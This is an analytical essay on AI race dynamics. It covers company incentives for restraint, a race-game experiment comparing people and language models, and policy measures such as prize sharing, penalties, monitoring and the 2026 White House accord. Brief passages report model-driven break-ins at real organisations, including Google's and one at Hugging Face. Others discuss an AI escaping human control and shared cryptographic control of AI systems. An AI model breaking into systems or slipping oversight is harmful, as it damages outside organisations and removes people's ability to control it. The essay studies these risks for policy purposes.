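Public support for common rules is therefore weak evidence. Owners would express it whether they feared for their position, thought themselves the best custodians or wanted attention. So would a large company that expected the rules to burden its smaller rivals. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has pointed out that technology companies often say one thing and pay their lobbyists to do the opposite. Whether the companies lobby for strict rules when a bill comes to a vote would be a better test than their essays.

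Publicity explains the record least well. Coxon wrote that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, whereas people exaggerating for effect would sound more alarmed in public. Google kept quiet about its break-ins until a newspaper asked. The hacks also hit real organisations, and a company gains little by advertising that its product attacks outsiders. Warnings can still bring some commercial benefit, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

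The money at stake matters. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars that AI could bring a "trap", Quartz reports. But profit alone does not easily explain why companies hold back finished models while they build better ones. Amodei called the delays to Anthropic's releases costly. An owner who wanted money above all would sell its best model, but staying ahead mainly requires having it. Musk's suggestion of withholding capabilities while research continues would suit an owner who wanted to stay ahead, because it gives up revenue but not the lead. Companies may also withhold models because they fear lawsuits and regulators, which is consistent with a profit motive.

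AI company leaders are probably sincere in believing that advanced AI will do more good than harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. These experiences explain why someone would want advanced AI soon, but not why Anthropic must be the company to build it, when several others are only a few months behind and their AI would presumably cure the same diseases.

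Amodei's explanation for that is a version of the custodial claim. He believed that a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic is supposed to set an example and use its appeal to recruits to influence other companies. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take an interest in it. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

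Anthropic made a plainer version of the custodial claim in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause and argued that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. Coxon, who had joined Anthropic because he considered it the more cautious company, attributes the same belief to his former colleagues. His testimony is valuable because he worked at both companies, but he is only one witness and was explaining why he disagreed with them.

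Outsiders can hardly distinguish the custodial claim from the fear of becoming a non-owner, because both lead an owner to support a halt for everybody and to refuse a long halt alone. The two should lead to different behavior when a rival is at least as careful, since a custodian should then be willing to let the rival win. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Anthropic and Google would claim to be such projects, and OpenAI is still competing with them. Anthropic has not offered to help anybody else finish first. Each company may sincerely believe that it is the most careful, since people often believe conclusions that suit them.

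The pauses are not decisive evidence either. An owner that feared losing its place could still halt for two or six weeks when its rivals were a few months behind, because in the decision rule such a pause hardly reduces its chance of winning, so long as they do not use the time to overtake it. A pause long enough for a company to lose its lead would be strong evidence against the fear of becoming a non-owner, but no leading company has yet taken one.

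Leaders and employees who disagree about much else say that no company can stop for long by itself, which closely fits one part of the owner's argument. Amodei also calls a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", much as OpenAI did in 2023. If he considers a halt undesirable, he might not stop even with proof that everyone else would. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

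### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can show how people behave when somebody else has set the payoffs. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a game in which two companies race, and in August 2026 they and other researchers repeated it with language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and compares how the people and the models played.

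In each round, both players secretly choose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Two safe players earn 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, which the players share if they are tied.

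The winner may then lose everything. The probability of this is a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. A player who is behind keeps all the points earned along the way, however recklessly it played. For players who make the same choice in every round, the rules give these expected points:

| Your expected points | Both safe | Only you unsafe | Only you safe | Both unsafe |
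|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum risk 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| Maximum risk 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| Maximum risk 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival and both do best if both play safe. When the maximum risk is 60%, a player choosing between always safe and always unsafe should play safe if it thinks the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough.

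A model of how successful strategies spread through a population predicted that raising the risk from 60% to 90% would cut the share of unsafe choices from 98% to 2%. But Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the groups facing these two risks. Across all the risk levels, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds, and individuals ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe. The rival's previous move predicted a person's next choice much better than the risk level did. People tended to answer an unsafe choice with another, and they took more risks when they were behind.

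The links with the rival's move and with falling behind come from Domingos and Han's exploratory analyses, so they are less certain than the result of the comparison planned in advance. But these links fit the companies' complaint that they cannot be careful while their competitors are not. They also suggest that owners who learn the danger is greater than they thought may change their behaviour less than a rational player would, and that seeing a rival show restraint might affect owners more than learning about the danger.

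The language models' average behavior varied even more. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model's games were much more alike than the human players' games, which covered nearly every pattern that Pham and colleagues identified.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although the theory of crowded races might suggest it would. Like the people who took risks to catch up, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading (20%). When Pham and colleagues told it to act for a risk-loving executive, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63%) than when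 last (50%).

We may learn little about strategy from these results, because the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In another test, showing a model the consequences of each choice raised its share of unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the rules were the same.

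The game also leaves out the shared catastrophe. Only a player who is leading or tied for the lead risks losing points, and one player's accident takes nothing from the other. That resembles a company ruined by its own failed product. To resemble an AI that escapes human control, the leader's accident would have to wipe out both players' points. Playing safe against a reckless rival would then be worth less, but matching the rival's recklessness would lose even more of its value, because two reckless players tie and an accident to either would ruin both. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player would need to be only 46% sure that the rival would play safe, instead of 68%, for playing safe to be the better choice. At 90%, that threshold would fall from 3% to about 0.3%. Players also could lose only their winnings, so the game cannot show how people would behave if they thought the race might kill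 them.

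## Measures that would weaken the pressure to race

A measure weakens the pressure to race only if it changes what owners gain and lose, or what they expect their rivals to do. It can make losing the race more bearable (premise 4), charge an owner for danger that would remain even if that owner held back (premise 3), give owners reason to believe their rivals would stop too (premise 2), or prevent anyone from building a lead (premise 1).

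### Making it less terrible to lose

An owner who would live well under a rival's AI has little reason to take risks to win, so Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. The earlier example had a prize of 100, an investment of 10, a 30% chance of alignment and a loss of 200 for each state in a catastrophe. Under Tan's equations, if the winner takes everything, the leader's expected payoff is 20 higher than the follower's. If the follower gets a third of the prize, both expect −130 and neither gains by going first.

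A larger prize requires a more equal split. The share that would make states deploy AGI only when a social planner would is

*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*).

This is 48% if each state loses 200 in a catastrophe, and 49.8% if each loses 2,000. In the Oxford model, a smaller share is enough when two teams compete. If the winner promises the loser a third of the prize, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero for teams that don't know their capabilities. With five teams, the winner would have to give each loser 19% and keep only 24%.

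One way to share the prize is a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Companies promise, before anyone knows who will win, to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. But by the time the promise falls due, the winner already has the AI. Losers would most need the clause if the winner had a decisive strategic advantage, but such a winner could ignore any court that tried to enforce it.

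Rivals could instead take their share in advance, by owning stock in the companies that develop AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes that these companies have shareholders from many countries, stronger corporate governance and less risk that a government seizes the shares. Something similar already exists on a small scale. Google competes with Anthropic but owns more than $100 billion of its shares, so it would lose less than other rivals if Anthropic won. However, somebody would still have to enforce shareholders' rights, and dividends will not reassure an owner who fears living under a rival's dictatorship more than being poor.

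Such an owner would want a share of control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) contains an early statement of that idea. It lists unsafe development races among the social conditions that could lead to extinction, and one of its 29 research directions is "shareable execution control", meaning ways for several parties to jointly control whether and how an AI system runs. For example, three companies could each hold part of a cryptographic key, and the system would run only if two of them agreed. Each company would have a say without needing its own system. But whoever houses the computers might copy the model, and each partner might keep a private project in reserve. Shared control also works only if the AI can be controlled, and an AI that one company can't control probably can't be controlled by three.

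A government could also take part of the prize for the public. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give Americans half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. The stock would go into a fund that Sanders estimates at $7 trillion (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). An independent seven-member commission would hold the voting shares, and every American would receive a yearly dividend (The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms*, 2026).

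The tax would reduce what shareholders gain by winning, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for them. In the first worked example of the decision rule, halving *W* reduces the gain from racing from 0.15 to 0.075, which is less than the 0.10 loss from the added danger, so the owner would stop racing. An owner who cares mainly about power would respond less to losing dividends, although the commission's votes could weaken the founders' control.

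The commission would itself become an AI owner, and it would answer to a public that expected a cheque every year. That could make a fast race more popular, though it should not if people compare the cheque with the danger. Split among 340 million Americans, $7 trillion is about $20,600 each. If a life is valued at $10 million, that compensates for an added risk of death of only 0.2%.

Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI development abroad. If they are right, the tax would do more to change who races than to stop the race, because it would not reduce the prize for foreign owners.

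### Charging the owner who takes the risk

The harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model, but a penalty that only the leader pays does not. If the leader owes a penalty *P* when its AI turns out to be misaligned, and the winner takes the whole prize, leading is better than following only if

*πV* − *I* > (1 − *π*)*P*.

Tan calculates that a penalty of 2*D*, or 400 in the example, would make the leader wait until deployment was worthwhile for both states together. The penalty has to equal the two states' combined losses because the leader's own loss cancels out of its decision. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller penalties still help.

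They may help more than that suggests, because removing the advantage of leading in a particular race takes much less than 2*D* if the prize is modest. These figures follow from Tan's equations with the same investment and chance of alignment:

| Prize | Follower's share needed, with no penalty | Penalty needed if the winner takes all | Penalty needed if the follower gets a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
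| 100 | 33% | 29 | 7 |
| 600 | 47% | 243 | 114 |
| 967 (the planner's threshold when *D* = 200) | 48% | 400 | 193 |

For a given prize, none of these amounts depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. A regulator could therefore base the penalty on what the winner would gain, which is easier to estimate than the harm from human extinction. The last column also shows why Tan recommends using both measures together.

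Nobody can collect a penalty after an extinction, so Tan proposes that the company put up the money beforehand, in escrow or in a catastrophe bond. The company would forfeit the money if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This is stricter than the equation, in which the leader pays only if its AI is misaligned. If forfeiture were certain, a penalty of 20 would be enough to remove the advantage of leading in a race for a prize of 100.

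The scheme depends on an assessor who can recognise a misaligned AI, which is hard to arrange while the companies say they have not solved alignment. Tan also accepts that an owner who expects permanent dominance might consider it worth the lost deposit. The players in Tan's model are states, which have no regulator above them, so a deposit is more practical for companies under one government.

Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, cited existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws as a way to hold developers accountable, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such laws can make a company pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but they don't change what it stands to gain or lose from a disaster that leaves no courts to enforce them.

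*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a matchmaker that would arrange deals in which AI labs share computing power, data and intellectual property. Because sharing speeds up progress, the labs would pay a fee that covers the added risk of catastrophe. The fee follows the economist Arthur Pigou's proposal to tax activities by the harm they do to others. A lab that bypasses the matchmaker would lose access to future deals. The mechanism works only if sharing is worth much more to the labs than the fee, and if somebody can put a price on the added risk. It also has to start before capabilities are advancing too quickly.

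### Making a rival's restraint believable

In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Martin writes that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure. AI stocks fell in the days after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

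The models differ on how much one company's commitment would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But in Gan's model with three labs, when one lab cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two only reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from making all three obey the same limit. If the commercial prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway, a slight cut by one lab can even lead the others to speed up.

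A joint promise would not hold by itself either. In Gan's analysis, labs acting in their joint interest would accept a month's delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole race) by at least 0.0025. A lab deciding alone would demand a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much, so each lab would be tempted to break the promise.

Outside evaluators and disclosure of internal models can reduce that temptation by exposing cheating sooner. As Fudenberg and Koh show, pacing is easier to sustain when firms cannot hide their progress for long. But the information has to reach rivals. The federal government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models is confidential, as advocates complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A confidential review may reassure officials, but OpenAI cannot learn from it whether Anthropic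 has slowed down.

Tan warns that monitoring can weaken or strengthen the pressure to race, depending on how close the developers are to AGI. If monitoring shows the leader that its rival is far from AGI, the leader knows it has time for safety work. But if it shows a follower that the leader is close to finishing, the follower may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan calls this breakout instability, and suggests sharing the prize so that the follower has less to fear.

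Monitoring between countries would need a treaty. Kupor opposes slowing AI on the grounds that adversaries would continue to advance it. That objection applies to the United States slowing down alone. A treaty that also bound China would meet it, provided that inspectors could detect a violation before the violator gained a decisive lead. Inspectors would have a better chance of doing so while training the best models requires enormous data centres. Counting chips would reveal much less if better algorithms made small data centres sufficient.

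Gan also considers a measure that targets premise 1, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead by speeding up. Each lab's research would also spread the benefits of earlier AGI and the added danger across all the labs in the same proportion, so no lab could gain from speed while leaving most of the risk to others. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly.

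Real publication is slower and less complete than in the model. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and a lab with a breakthrough has a strong reason to keep it secret. Published findings would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, so an American company that fears China would face a closer race.

### Changing the number and kind of competitors

If crowded races are more dangerous, governments could reduce the number of racers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some cases. In Gan's main example, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. A merger changes an owner's expectations by removing a rival that might overtake it. But it also leaves fewer people in charge of a very powerful technology, which makes premise 4 more frightening for everyone else.

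In the same model, limiting computing power makes AGI safer only if the number of firms is above the critical number. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, so a limit would delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it came. Nobody knows whether the industry is above or below the critical number. Dziuda, one of the three researchers, told UChicago Harris that governments might both reduce the number of competitors and support those that remain.

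The same researchers see merit in a public developer that puts safety before speed, which could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. The earlier example with ten firms suggests why. In that example, winning was worth −20 to a firm, and losing to a reckless rival was worth −60. If a public lab had only a 10% risk of causing doom, losing to it would be worth −10, so a firm would rather see the public lab win than win itself. The firm would drop out if doing so passed more than 80% of its chance of winning to the public lab.

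That requires a public lab that is fast enough to have a real chance of winning and stays careful when it gets close. A government that wanted to beat China might not let the lab stay careful, and a public lab that raced like the others would be another competitor.

### What had changed by December 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, covers safety controls but not the speed of AI development. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. The law firm Crowell & Moring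 describes it as a light regulatory approach in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to have met by then.

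Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed as before. But it could lower the risk. If audits led every lab in Gan's model to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by also moving computing power from customers to research. The accord's effect on what the companies expect of each other is harder to judge. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they are in a stag hunt, where a believable promise can be enough to secure cooperation, those meetings may help more than Gan's model allows. However, the accord doesn't require the companies to publish their audits, so rivals may learn little from them.

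On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California over their leaders' support for slowing down. They sued on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within a day, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one.

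Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs object to an agreement to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. Whatever its legal merits, the suit discourages coordinated restraint but not restraint by one company, even though coordination is what ends the race in most of the models. Gan notes that the law already treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently than agreements on prices or output. Gan also points out that a common limit on research would free computing power for customers. They would get better service from existing models but wait longer for new ones, so it is unclear whether they would be worse off overall.

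Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by making the rule itself. Under the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei requested, each American company could expect its domestic rivals to wait too, so it would lose no ground to them. The wait would not slow Chinese companies. Sanders's bill would instead change the owners' payoffs. Neither proposal was law at the beginning of December.

### Who profits from common rules

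Many critics suspect the companies want rules because rules keep competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. The plaintiffs' lawyer calls the alleged slowdown agreement self-serving. *China Daily* made a similar complaint on behalf of China, calling the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026).

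Bueno de Mesquita replies that a firm can want common rules because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The firm need not be public-spirited to want them for this reason, and it may also be after higher profits. Gan defines the common rule as the one that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, so a benefit to incumbents is no evidence that a rule is useless. The labs in Gan's model also ignore the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, and counting that harm could justify a stricter rule than the labs would choose.

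The objection is stronger against some measures than others. Consolidation directly protects the firms that remain, and an expensive licence for every developer would burden start-ups most. A limit on only the most capable models would mainly restrict the leaders, though it could also stop challengers from overtaking them. Legislators could tax away the extra profit that a rule brings, and companies that still supported the rule would be harder to accuse of wanting it for the money.
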